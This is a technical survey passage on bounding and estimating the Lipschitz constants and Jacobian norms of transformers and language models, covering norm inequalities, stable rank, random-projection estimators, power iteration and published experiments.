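In transformers, the usual bound for an attention layer with several heads can add further error because it sums the bounds of the heads, as if they all pushed the output in the same direction. Both BERT and the smallest GPT-2 have 12 heads in each layer. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, say that residual connections, as well as attention, make reliable bounds difficult to obtain for transformers.

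### Building a transformer with a small constant

Because an existing model's constant is hard to bound, some researchers build models whose constant is small by design. Kim and colleagues replaced the scores xᵢᵀAxⱼ with the negative squared distance between transformed versions of the two token vectors. If the same matrix transforms both vectors, this form of attention has a finite constant over all inputs, with a bound that grows slightly faster than √n.

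Furuya and colleagues make each layer a step of gradient descent on a convex function. If the step is small enough relative to the function's curvature, it never moves two points farther apart. Their attention layer subtracts a weighted average of transformed token vectors from the current vector, and this average is the gradient of a convex function. The Lipschitz constant with respect to the current vector is then at most 1 for any number of layers and any context length.

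They also prove that models of this kind can approximate, to any desired accuracy, any single-output function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 in the current vector and finite in the context. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Prompt sensitivity poses a further difficulty because rewording a prompt changes the context. The models' constant with respect to the context is finite, but it depends on the number of layers and the range of the inputs and has no fixed limit of 1.

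In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) measured the practical drawbacks of such constraints. They removed layer normalisation, modified the attention and the residual connections, and limited the spectral norm of every weight matrix throughout training. They then combined the bounds of the model's parts into a bound for the whole model.

On small problems, keeping the bound small reduced accuracy little or not at all. Two simple image classifiers both reached about 45% accuracy, although their bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8. The one with the smaller bound also kept more of its accuracy when the researchers altered the images to mislead it. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 correctly predicted the next token of Shakespeare's text 60% of the time.

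Bounding the Lipschitz constant reduced accuracy much more in a transformer with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. With a bound below 10, it predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model of the same kind. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. These models are tiny by current standards, and no comparable result exists for a model close to the size of those in commercial use.

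A model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ may still be stable. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, while the ordinary model's reached 148,480. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case, but the size of its activations is only indirect evidence about its sensitivity, and its true constant is unknown. The loss of 18 percentage points in accuracy thus comes from requiring a small bound that one can prove by combining layers. A model with a small true constant but no such bound might be considerably more accurate.

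## What the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian does and does not bound

Together, two inequalities give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant *L* from the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at a prompt, but the norm must first be divided by a factor that can be as large as 64 for a mid-sized model.

### The lower bound on L

Let σ₁ be the largest singular value of the Jacobian *J* at some input, and let *r* be the rank of *J*, which is the number of singular values that are not zero. The spectral norm is σ₁, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of all *r* squared singular values. That sum is at least σ₁², because σ₁² is one of its terms, and at most r·σ₁², because no term is larger. Taking square roots gives

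‖J‖₂ ≤ ‖J‖_F ≤ √r · ‖J‖₂.

The two norms are equal when the rank is 1. They differ by the full factor √r when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

*Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* states this inequality alongside the fact that the spectral norm at any point is at most *L*. Dividing the right-hand half by √r and combining the two gives

‖J(x)‖_F / √r ≤ ‖J(x)‖₂ ≤ L.

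The Frobenius norm divided by √r is therefore a lower bound on *L* at every input, and the largest such value in a set of prompts is the best bound the set provides. The bound still holds if *r* is replaced by a larger number, so the exact rank is not needed. If the output is the last position's hidden state, which has *d* numbers, the rank is at most *d*. The rank is also at most *d* for the logits, although there are far more of them, because the output layer computes them all from those *d* numbers.

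Llama 3 8B, a Meta model that the paper tests, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so √r is at most 64. If the Frobenius norm at some prompt is 50, then *L* is at least 50/64, or about 0.78. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* divides the norm of an *n* × *n* Jacobian by *n* rather than √n, which gives a valid but much weaker lower bound of 50/4,096, or about 0.012.

Without the division, the Frobenius norm is not a lower bound on L. For example, the linear map that multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 4 has the Jacobian diag(3, 4) everywhere, so L = 4, but the Frobenius norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing by √2 gives 3.54, which is below 4.

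The Frobenius norm at one input is not an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant either, because the function may be nearly flat there and steep elsewhere. For example, tanh(100x) is nearly flat at x = 0.1 but steep near x = 0. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, but if two tokens have logits 20 and 0, their probabilities are almost exactly 1 and 0, and the Frobenius norm of its Jacobian is about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

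If one could take the supremum of the Frobenius norm over a whole convex domain, the result would be a valid upper bound:

L ≤ sup ‖J(x)‖_F ≤ √r · L.

But finding this supremum would require searching the same region of inputs as finding *L* itself.

### Whether lowering the Frobenius norm lowers the spectral norm

Many uses of the norm require knowing only which of two models has the smaller constant *L*, or whether training has reduced it. *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* argues that reducing the Frobenius norm "often corresponds to a decrease in the spectral norm" because the gap between the two norms is bounded.

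A Jacobian's spectral norm can rise while its Frobenius norm falls, even though the Frobenius norm is always between 1 and √n times the spectral norm, where n is the number of singular values. Suppose a Jacobian has four singular values of 3, and training changes them to 5, 0, 0 and 0. The Frobenius norm falls from 6 to 5, while the spectral norm rises from 3 to 5. With 4,096 singular values, the spectral norm could rise almost 64-fold while the Frobenius norm fell. For example, if all the values started at 1 and training changed one to 63.9 and the rest to 0, the Frobenius norm would fall from 64 to 63.9, while the spectral norm would rise from 1 to 63.9.

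A fall in the Frobenius norm does guarantee a lower spectral norm if the new Frobenius norm is below the old spectral norm, because the new spectral norm cannot exceed the new Frobenius norm. In the example with four singular values, the Frobenius norm would have to drop from 6 to below 3. After any smaller drop, all the remaining sensitivity could lie in one direction, and the spectral norm would then be at least as high as before. If we know only the old Frobenius norm and the rank r, the old spectral norm could be as low as ‖J‖_F/√r. For a rank of 4,096, the Frobenius norm must therefore fall by more than a factor of 64 to guarantee a lower spectral norm.

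The word "often" could still be accurate, because the singular values of real models may tend to shrink together. There is some reason to expect this when training penalises the Frobenius norm directly. The gradient of ½‖J‖_F² with respect to the entries of *J* is *J*, so a small step of gradient descent on those entries would multiply the whole matrix by a number just below 1. Every singular value and both norms would shrink in the same proportion. But training adjusts the model's weights, not the entries of *J*, and the task may require some directions to stay steep, so the shrinkage can be uneven.

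This argument has some force for JACHESS, a training method in the 2025 thesis *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*. JACHESS minimises the norms of the Jacobians and Hessians (matrices of second derivatives) of a model's layers. The argument has little force for the main comparison in *Disentangling Latent Shifts*, between the Frobenius norms of models adapted to a task in different ways. The method with the lowest norm trains a model to reproduce another model's predictions and has no Jacobian penalty. Its lower Frobenius norm may well come with a lower spectral norm, but one would have to measure the spectral norm to find out.

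### The average effect of random noise

The Frobenius norm measures exactly how strongly a function responds, on average, to small random noise. Let δ be a random perturbation whose coordinates have mean zero, variance s² and no correlation with one another. For small δ the output changes by about *J*δ, and the squared length of this change is

‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ = Σᵢⱼ (JᵀJ)ᵢⱼ δᵢδⱼ.

The average of δᵢδⱼ is s² when i = j and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal entries of *J*ᵀ*J* contribute to the average. These entries add up to ‖J‖_F², and therefore

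E‖Jδ‖² = s² · ‖J‖_F²,

where E stands for the average over the noise. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* gives a proof in terms of matrix traces. The same identity allows researchers to estimate the norm from a few random vectors without building the Jacobian.

The Jacobian of the linear function f(x₁, x₂) = (3x₁, 4x₁ + 5x₂) from the first section has a Frobenius norm of √50. Suppose the perturbation is (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability, so that each coordinate has variance 1. The squared output change is 90 for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and 10 for the other two. The average is 50, which equals the squared Frobenius norm.

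The identity holds only for squared lengths. The average length of the output change in this example is (9.49 + 3.16)/2 = 6.32, which is less than √50 = 7.07. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* equates the average unsquared length with the Frobenius norm in a derivation about training on noisy inputs, but in general the average is less than or equal to it. This error matters little for Gaussian noise, because the average length is always between about 80% and 100% of s·‖J‖_F. Training a model to resist such noise therefore still penalises the Frobenius norm, at least approximately and for small perturbations.

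The worst response can be much larger than the average response when the input has many dimensions. If a prompt consists of *N* numbers, the random perturbation has a typical length of s·√N and the output change has a typical length of s·‖J‖_F, so the typical stretch is ‖J‖_F/√N. A prompt of 100 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has N = 409,600 and √N = 640. If the Frobenius norm is 50, random noise is typically stretched by a factor of 50/640 = 0.078. The spectral norm could be anywhere from 0.78 to 50, so the worst direction stretches a perturbation between 10 and 640 times as much as a typical random direction. This is consistent with Brau and colleagues' observation that the most damaging small perturbations rarely occur by chance.

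Replacing "big" with "large" in a prompt moves one token's embedding in a particular direction, and other rewordings favour other directions. Such changes are neither random noise nor deliberately the worst possible perturbation. If the perturbations have mean zero and covariance matrix *C*, the expected squared output change is the trace of *J C J*ᵀ. For the Jacobian diag(3, 4), noise of variance 1 in the first coordinate alone gives an expected squared change of 9, and in the second alone, 16. The squared Frobenius norm is 25 in both cases because it weights every direction equally, including the many that no rewording follows.

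### Stable rank

How misleading the Frobenius norm can be as a substitute for the spectral norm depends on how many directions share the sensitivity. The stable rank measures this:

stable rank = ‖J‖_F² / ‖J‖₂².

The stable rank of a Jacobian is the square of the ratio of its Frobenius norm to its spectral norm, and it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. A Jacobian with singular values 3, 3, 3 and 3 has a stable rank of 4, while one with singular values 5, 0, 0 and 0 has a stable rank of 1. For diag(3, 4), the stable rank is 25/16, or about 1.56.

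The ordinary rank counts every nonzero singular value equally, but very small values barely affect the stable rank. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 1 and 4,095 values of 0.001 has a rank of 4,096 and a stable rank of 1.004. Under the inequality, its Frobenius norm could be up to 64 times its spectral norm, but it is only 0.2% larger.

The singular values of large matrices often decay roughly as a power law, meaning that the *k*-th largest is proportional to 1/k^α for some exponent α. The ratio of the norms then depends heavily on the exponent. For 4,096 singular values, the sums give:

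| Size of the k-th singular value | Stable rank | Frobenius norm / spectral norm | Share of squared Frobenius norm in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 1.64 | 1.28 | 99% |
| 1/√k | 8.90 | 2.98 | 58% |
| 1/k^(1/4) | 126.5 | 11.2 | 15% |
| all equal | 4,096 | 64 | 2% |

If the singular values decay as 1/k, the Frobenius norm is 28% larger than the spectral norm, and adding more singular values hardly changes this. If they decay as 1/√k, the ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm keeps growing, but slowly. Doubling the number of singular values from 4,096 to 8,192 raises it from 2.98 to 3.10.

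Computing the stable rank requires the spectral norm, but even a rough range for the stable rank would make comparisons of Frobenius norms more reliable. Suppose the spectra of two models follow power laws with decays between 1/k and 1/√k. If one model's Frobenius norm is more than 2.98/1.28 = 2.33 times the other's, its spectral norm must be larger too. A 20% difference between their Frobenius norms would not show which model has the larger spectral norm.

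### Measured spectra of language models

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies a tool from Anthropic that uses an averaged Jacobian to relate a model's hidden states to words. The paper also computes ordinary Jacobians for four openly available models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. The 96 prompts came from 16 public datasets, including Wikipedia in six languages, computer code, poems, contracts and recipes, and each was cut to its first 57 tokens. The paper computes 768 Jacobians per model and plots their singular values with fitted power laws.

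These matrices differ from the Jacobian that stability studies usually report. They start at the model's middle block instead of the embeddings, so they omit the first half of the network. They also describe how the hidden state at one position affects the final hidden state at the next position. Residual connections don't move information between positions, so all the influence in these matrices passes through attention. A Jacobian from a position to itself also includes an identity matrix, because residual connections carry the position's vector forward unchanged. The identity's singular values are all 1, so adding it could make the spectrum flatter and the stable rank higher.

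Ostrow and colleagues kept the top 100 singular values of each matrix because the smaller ones may be noisy. Those 100 are enough to examine the steepest directions but may not determine the Frobenius norm. As the table shows, they contain nearly all of the squared norm if the decay is 1/k, but miss 42% of it if the decay is 1/√k. Extending the fitted power law to the remaining values would give an estimate of the stable rank, but it would assume that the law holds for thousands of values outside the fit.

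Averaging Jacobians before computing the stable rank can also change the result. Ostrow and colleagues prove that matrices with identical, steeply decaying spectra can have an average whose spectrum is flat. For example, diag(5, 1) and diag(1, 5) each have a spectral norm of 5 and a stable rank of 1.04. Their average, diag(3, 3), has a spectral norm of 3 and a stable rank of 2, so its sensitivity is spread over more directions. In the four language models, too, the singular values of the averaged Jacobian differed from those of the individual Jacobians. The average of the individual Jacobians' stable ranks is therefore a better measure of the gap between the norms at real prompts than the stable rank of the averaged Jacobian.

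In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) measured a modified "detached" Jacobian from the embeddings to the final output vector in models from six families, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. Golden describes the spectra as extremely low in rank, with a few singular values far above the rest. If the same were true of the ordinary Jacobian, its Frobenius norm would be close to its spectral norm.

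Golden computes the detached Jacobian by treating the attention weights, the denominators in the normalisation layers and the nonlinear factors in the activation functions as constants while differentiating. Multiplying the prompt's embeddings by the resulting matrices reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output in this way, but it describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. The detached Jacobian leaves out any effect those changes have on the quantities held constant, and Golden notes that it can be extremely different at a nearby input.

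The three-token attention example from the previous section shows how much the detached Jacobian can omit. With tokens 0, 100 and −100, the ordinary derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is 6,667. Nearly all of it comes from changes in the attention weights, and holding them constant reduces the derivative to 1/3. The detached Jacobian can also be too large. Doubling the input vector to RMSNorm leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of the small constant ε, so the ordinary Jacobian maps that vector to almost zero. The detached Jacobian maps it to the layer's entire output.

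In the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B, Golden also found that the stable rank of the detached map from the embeddings to each layer's output fell steadily with depth. The stable rank of the individual layers' maps did not fall steadily and had a large peak near the end of the network. A fall with depth is plausible for ordinary Jacobians too, because they are also products of matrices from successive layers. If every layer stretched the same direction by a factor of 1.1 and left the others unchanged, 28 layers would stretch that direction by a factor of 14.4. However, the layers of a trained model need not all stretch the same direction, so a fall is not guaranteed.

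Golden analyses the effect of one token at a time, as do Ostrow and colleagues, but a change to a prompt can affect many tokens at once. The Jacobian for a whole prompt consists of the matrices for its tokens, placed side by side. Suppose a prompt has 57 tokens, whose matrices all have rank 1 and the same norm. If the tokens all move the output in the same direction, the combined Jacobian still has rank 1, and its Frobenius and spectral norms are equal. If each token moves the output in a direction perpendicular to all the others, the stable rank is 57, and the Frobenius norm is √57, or about 7.5, times the spectral norm. A low stable rank for each token therefore does not guarantee that the two norms are close for the whole prompt.

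## Estimating the norm without building the Jacobian

The Jacobian for a whole prompt is usually too large to store. Llama 3 8B has embeddings of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a 1,000-token prompt is an input of 4,096,000 numbers. The Jacobian of the logits then has about 5.3 × 10¹¹ entries and takes up about 1 terabyte at two bytes per entry. If the output is the last hidden state instead, the matrix has only 4,096 rows but still takes up 34 gigabytes, about twice as much as the model's weights. But the Frobenius norm is a single number, and one can estimate it without building the matrix.

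### Products with the Jacobian

Neural-network software can multiply a Jacobian by a vector without computing the Jacobian's entries. A vector-Jacobian product is *J*ᵀ*u*, where *u* has one number for each output. The software runs the model forward, computes the number *u*·*f*(*x*), and backpropagates it, applying the chain rule from the output back to the input to get the gradient *J*ᵀ*u*. A backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, or about twice as much if the software also computes gradients for the weights.

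The Jacobian-vector product *Jv*, where *v* has one number for each component of the input, is the rate at which the outputs change when the input moves in the direction *v*. Software computes it by carrying derivatives along with the values during a forward pass. This takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

If *u* is 1 for one output and 0 for the rest, the backward pass returns one row of the Jacobian. One can add the row's squared entries to a running total and then discard the row, so computing the exact Frobenius norm of the hidden state's Jacobian takes 4,096 backward passes. The logits' Jacobian has 128,256 rows, but 4,096 passes are enough for it too. The logits are *Wh*, where *W* is the output layer's matrix and *h* is the normalised hidden state, and replacing *W* with a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix *R* for which *R*ᵀ*R* = *W*ᵀ*W* doesn't change the norm.

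Running thousands of passes is practical for a few prompts but not at every step of training. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, recount that Gu and Rigazio proposed penalising the norm in 2014 but did not implement it because it required too much computation. Sokolić and colleagues implemented the penalty in 2017 with one backward pass per output. When there were many outputs, they used a separate penalty for each layer instead.

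### Random projections

Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, replaced the full set of rows with random combinations of them. The idea is an application of a method that Hutchinson published in 1989 for estimating the trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. It works as follows:

1. Run the model forward on the prompt and keep the intermediate values.
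2. Draw a vector *u* with one independent standard normal number (mean 0, variance 1) for each output.
3. Multiply *u* by the output to get the single number *u*·*f*(*x*), and backpropagate it to the embeddings.
4. Square the length of the resulting gradient, *J*ᵀ*u*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for *p* draws and average the squared lengths. The square root of the average is the estimate of ‖J‖_F.

The average in step 5 is an unbiased estimate of ‖J‖_F². The proof is the previous section's argument about random noise, with *J*ᵀ in place of *J*:

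E‖Jᵀu‖² = Σᵢⱼ (JJᵀ)ᵢⱼ E[uᵢuⱼ] = Σᵢ (JJᵀ)ᵢᵢ = ‖J‖_F².

The proof uses only the averages of uᵢuⱼ, so it also holds when the entries of *u* are +1 or −1 with equal probability instead of normal. For the linear function f(x₁, x₂) = (3x₁, 4x₁ + 5x₂), the vector (1, 1) gives *J*ᵀ*u* = (7, 5), with squared length 74, and (1, −1) gives (−1, −5), with squared length 26. Reversing both signs of *u* leaves the squared length unchanged, so the average over all four vectors is 50, the squared Frobenius norm of *J*.

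Step 5 averages the squared lengths before taking the root because averaging the lengths themselves can give an estimate up to 20% too low.

### Unit-length vectors need a correction

Some implementations rescale *u* to length 1. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so with *m* outputs each squared entry averages 1/m instead of 1. The average squared length of the gradient is then ‖J‖_F²/m, and multiplying it by *m* recovers the squared norm.

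Hoffman and colleagues include this factor in their exact identity and their algorithm, but omit it from the averaging formula between them. The JACHESS paper, *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, derives the estimator with standard normal vectors, but its final formula is stated for vectors normalised to unit length and omits the factor. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that formula would give a norm 64 times too small. The later thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, uses standard normal vectors, so the unit length may be a mistake in the paper's description rather than in the experiments.

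A missing factor does no harm when comparing two models with the same number of outputs, as long as both measurements omit it. In a training penalty, it usually just changes the penalty's strength. JACHESS is an exception because it divides the penalty among layers by applying softmax to the negatives of their estimated norms. Two layers with norms of 10 and 12 would get 88% and 12% of the penalty. If both norms were underestimated by a factor of 64, the shares would be 51% and 49%.

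### How many draws are enough

The error depends on the singular values σᵢ. Rotating a standard normal vector gives another standard normal vector, so one can describe *u* by its components gᵢ along the Jacobian's singular directions in the output space, and

‖Jᵀu‖² = Σ σᵢ² gᵢ².

Each gᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, since the average of the fourth power of a standard normal number is 3. The variance of one draw is therefore 2Σσᵢ⁴, and averaging *p* draws divides it by *p*. The standard error of the squared norm, relative to its true value, is

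√(2·Σσᵢ⁴/p) / Σσᵢ².

If the Jacobian has 1,000 equal singular values, the relative standard error of the squared-norm estimate is √(2/1,000), or about 4.5%, for a single draw. If it has only one nonzero singular value, the error is √2, or about 141%, for a single draw and about 14% for an average of 100 draws. When these errors are small, the relative error in the norm itself is about half as large.

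The relative error is at most √(2/(p·s)), where *s* is the stable rank, so it can be large only when the stable rank is low. A low stable rank also means that the Frobenius norm is close to the spectral norm, so the estimator is least reliable when the Frobenius norm would be the best substitute for the spectral norm. For a rank-one Jacobian with 4,096 outputs, reducing the error in the norm to 1% takes 5,000 draws, while computing the norm exactly takes only 4,096 backward passes.

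*Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) proves a bound on the probability of a large error and uses it to derive a rule for the number of draws. The rule takes the smaller of two quantities where the bound requires the larger. For an error of 10% in the squared norm and a stable rank of 1, the printed rule gives only a tenth of the draws the bound requires.

Other random vectors can reduce the error. Hoffman and colleagues derive the exact variance for unit-length vectors and show that the relative variance of one draw is at most 2(m − 1)/(m + 2). For a classifier with 10 outputs, the worst relative error is therefore 122% instead of 141%, but with thousands of outputs the two are almost the same. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) recommends entries of ±1 because they minimise the variance. In the two-output example,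 they reduce the standard error of one draw from 64 to 24. The error falls because every uᵢ² is exactly 1, so the diagonal entries of *JJ*ᵀ add none. The reduction is small when thousands of outputs respond to the same changes in the input, because most of the error then comes from the off-diagonal entries.

During training, one random vector per input can be enough, because the errors partly cancel across a batch and from step to step. Hoffman and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits in batches of 100 images. With one random vector per image, the accuracy and Jacobian norm were nearly the same as with the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without a penalty, and about twice as long for the most computationally demanding network they tried. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (2026), which trains networks to simulate fluids and other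 physical systems, also uses a single random vector for speed, despite the estimate's "considerable variance".

With one draw per prompt, the average over 100 prompts may be fairly accurate because errors can cancel, but the estimate for any single prompt is mostly noise. Taking the largest estimate is worse, because it favours overestimates. If 100 prompts all had rank-one Jacobians with the same norm, the largest one-draw estimate would typically be about 2.7 times the true value. This bias can affect the lower bound on *L* in the previous section, which uses the largest norm in a set of prompts.

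The singular values are usually unknown, so one has to judge the error from the draws. The spread of the *p* squared lengths gives a standard error. *RB-LDC* (2026) suggests comparing estimates from separate subsets of the draws, which also works here.

### Whether the spectral norm costs more

Researchers usually justify the Frobenius norm by its lower cost, as *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* does. Varga and colleagues go further and say that even approximating the spectral norm is "infeasible" for functions with several outputs. These claims are too strong, because a standard method called power iteration approximates the spectral norm with the same kinds of products:

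1. Draw a random vector *u* over the outputs and compute *g* = *J*ᵀ*u* with a backward pass.
2. Rescale *g* to length 1 and compute *Jg* with a Jacobian-vector product. The length of *Jg* is an estimate of the spectral norm.
3. Rescale *Jg* to length 1, use it as the new *u*, and repeat.

Each pass multiplies the vector's component along every singular direction by that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value gradually dominates. Drawing more random vectors would be a poor way to find this direction. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) proves, for a related matrix, that the chance of a random vector aligning with the top direction falls exponentially with the dimension.

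The table compares the number of passes needed after the initial forward pass. Every row except the last is for 4,096 singular values, and the power-iteration counts are for a starting vector with equal components along all singular directions. A random start may need somewhat more or fewer passes.

| Nonzero singular values | Error of squared Frobenius norm, one draw | Draws for a 5% error in the Frobenius norm | Passes for a 5% error in the spectral norm |
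|---|---|---|---|
| only one | 141% | 200 | 2 |
| k-th value is 1/k | 89% | 80 | 3 |
| k-th value is 1/√k | 20% | 5 | 5 |
| k-th value is 1/k^(1/4) | 3.3% | 1 | 7 |
| 1,000 equal values | 4.5% | 1 | 2 |

Estimating the spectral norm takes much less computation than estimating the Frobenius norm when a few directions carry most of the sensitivity, but more when many directions share it unequally. Power iteration, which estimates the spectral norm, performs worst when one singular value is slightly larger than thousands of others. If one value is 1.1 and the other 4,095 are 1, the estimate stays near 1 for dozens of passes and is only halfway to 1.1 after 44, so it can appear to have converged before it has.

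Apart from rounding error, every estimate from power iteration is at most the true spectral norm, so it is a lower bound on *L* without the division by √r that the Frobenius norm requires. For a fixed set of prompts, the computation required is a weak reason to avoid the spectral norm.

Saving compute is a stronger reason to use the Frobenius norm in training. One backward pass gives an unbiased estimate of the squared Frobenius norm, and separate random draws can run in parallel. Power iteration needs at least two passes, usually more, and must run them one after another.

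### Random vectors on the input side

One can also estimate the norm from the input side by averaging ‖Jv‖² over random vectors *v* in the input space. This average equals ‖J‖_F² by the identity for random noise in the previous section. With normally distributed vectors, the relative error is the same as on the output side, because *JJ*ᵀ and *J*ᵀ*J* have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, describe both versions and prefer the output side because its backward passes reuse the forward pass that training already needs, whereas the input side requires an additional forward pass.

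Sampling on the input side uses less memory, because a Jacobian-vector product does not require storing every layer's intermediate values, as a backward pass does. It also lets the researcher choose which input changes to measure. For example, Walker and colleagues use random vectors perpendicular to the input to measure sensitivity in those directions alone. In a language model, one could vary only the embeddings of a few tokens, or draw vectors with the same covariance as the embedding changes that real rewordings produce.

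One can also estimate the norm without derivatives by adding small noise to the input and measuring how far the output moves. Walker and colleagues show that the average of ‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖²/s² approaches ‖J‖_F² as the noise's standard deviation *s* approaches zero. This method needs only forward passes, but the model must accept altered embeddings, so it doesn't work with services that accept only text.

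The output side is more convenient for comparing layers because a single backward pass yields the gradient with respect to every layer's input. *Q-WAM* (2026) points this out in presenting a method for compressing "world action" models. The method uses 12 backward passes per input, however many layers the model has, instead of the 448 that exact Jacobians would take.

### Attention code and numerical precision

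Much current software computes attention without storing the full matrix of attention weights, and recalculates them in small blocks during the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation works with this code, so the output-side estimator does too. But many versions do not support Jacobian-vector products, which power iteration and the usual input-side estimator need. These versions also lack support for derivatives of gradients, which training with a Jacobian penalty requires because the penalty is computed from a gradient.

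Switching to plain attention solves the problem but takes more memory. In a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, attention weights stored at two bytes each fill about 2 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens and 131 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens. The finite-noise method needs no derivatives, so it avoids this extra memory use.

Low precision affects the finite-noise method most. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* runs its Llama models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant decimal digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the format cannot represent a change of 0.01 in a logit near 20. Larger noise would produce a visible change, but the slope may vary too much over that distance for the result to describe the Jacobian at the prompt.

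Backpropagation avoids subtracting two nearly equal outputs, but summing millions of small squares can still cause large rounding errors. Suppose the gradient has length 50 and its 4,096,000 entries are equal in size. Each square is about 0.0006, and they should add up to 2,500. A running total in bfloat16 would stop at 0.25, because 0.25 plus 0.0006 rounds back to 0.25. Many libraries use 32-bit totals internally to prevent this, and converting the gradient to 32 bits before squaring it is a safeguard that adds little computation. The conversion cannot remove rounding errors from the backward pass, so it is worth repeating a few measurements with the whole model in 32-bit precision.

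## How closely pointwise Jacobian norms track the Lipschitz constant in experiments

Anyone who reports Jacobian norms at sampled inputs in place of the Lipschitz constant assumes that some of those inputs lie near the function's steepest point. The most cited evidence for this assumption comes from Khromov and Singh, whose study was released in 2023 and published in 2024. They measured slopes in ordinary trained networks, nearly all image classifiers, and compared the results with upper bounds and with wider searches of the input space.

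### Bounds from below and above

Khromov and Singh tracked three numbers for each network:

- The lower bound is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any input in a sample, usually the training set.
- The average norm is the mean of those spectral norms over the same sample.
- The upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

The true constant *L* lies between the lower and upper bounds. The average norm can't exceed the lower bound and may be far below it.

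Dividing the distance between two outputs by the distance between their inputs also gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. On a small network trained for 50,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the largest such ratio was 8.8, while the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4. A ratio between distant inputs tends to give a weaker bound because it averages over the steep and flat stretches between them.

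### Small networks

When a network has only two inputs, one can compute its Jacobian norm on a fine grid over the whole domain. Khromov and Singh drew 15 points from each of three overlapping classes in a square with sides of length 10, and trained a ReLU network until it classified all 45 correctly. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 on a grid of a million points, a difference of less than 6%. Extending the grid to a square twice as wide gave the same maximum. The upper bound from the layer product was 389.1, or 2.7 times the grid's maximum.

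A grid is impossible for a network with 40 inputs, so the norm was instead computed at about a million points, consisting of the training and test data and weighted averages of random pairs of those data points. The largest norm in this larger set was much closer to the lower bound than to the upper bound. But it is also only a lower bound, because the points cover a negligible part of the 40-dimensional space.

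### Networks trained on photographs

ResNet50 classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Using 200,000 of the training images, Khromov and Singh found that the upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant exceeded the lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training, when the weights were random.

A gap of this size makes the upper bound useless, but it doesn't show that *L* is close to the lower bound. To test whether it is, the researchers used ResNet18, a smaller network of the same family. They computed the Jacobian norm at every ImageNet training image, picked the 1,000 images with the highest norms, and then computed the norm at the averages of a million pairs of these images. There are only 499,500 distinct pairs, so the million apparently counts each pair in both orders. The distribution of norms shifted upwards by less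 than a factor of two.

This result makes it less likely that much steeper slopes are common between training images, but it can't rule them out, because the test sampled only midpoints and could have missed a narrow steep band like the one in tanh(100x).

The maximum also depends on how many inputs one samples. For ResNet18, Khromov and Singh drew random subsets of the training images and compared the largest norm in each with the largest in the full set:

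| Images in the subset | Average largest norm | Shortfall from the full set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.5 | 20.9% |
| 100,000 | 235.0 | 15.7% |
| 200,000 | 249.3 | 10.5% |
| 400,000 | 262.2 | 5.9% |

Each doubling still raised the maximum by about 5 percentage points. Studies of language models often use a few hundred prompts or fewer, and their maxima could fall short by much more. Comparing the maxima of two models is fair only if both come from the same inputs, or at least from samples of the same size.

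There is less evidence for transformers. Khromov and Singh measured one vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on 50,000 ImageNet images in a single run. They had no upper bound for it because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant to include in the product of layer constants. They also computed norms for smaller vision transformers at a million weighted averages of images, but that again compares one lower bound with another.

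### Where the steepest slopes lie

Khromov and Singh explain why the lower bound is close to the Lipschitz constant by the position of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In the two-dimensional example, the output changed fastest near the boundary, which ran close to the training points. They argue that the same holds for larger networks, since adversarial examples show that a small step from an ordinary input can cross a boundary.

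However, the example favours this explanation because its classes overlap. A network that fits all 45 points has to change steeply between close neighbours with different labels. Photographs of different things are rarely so close together.

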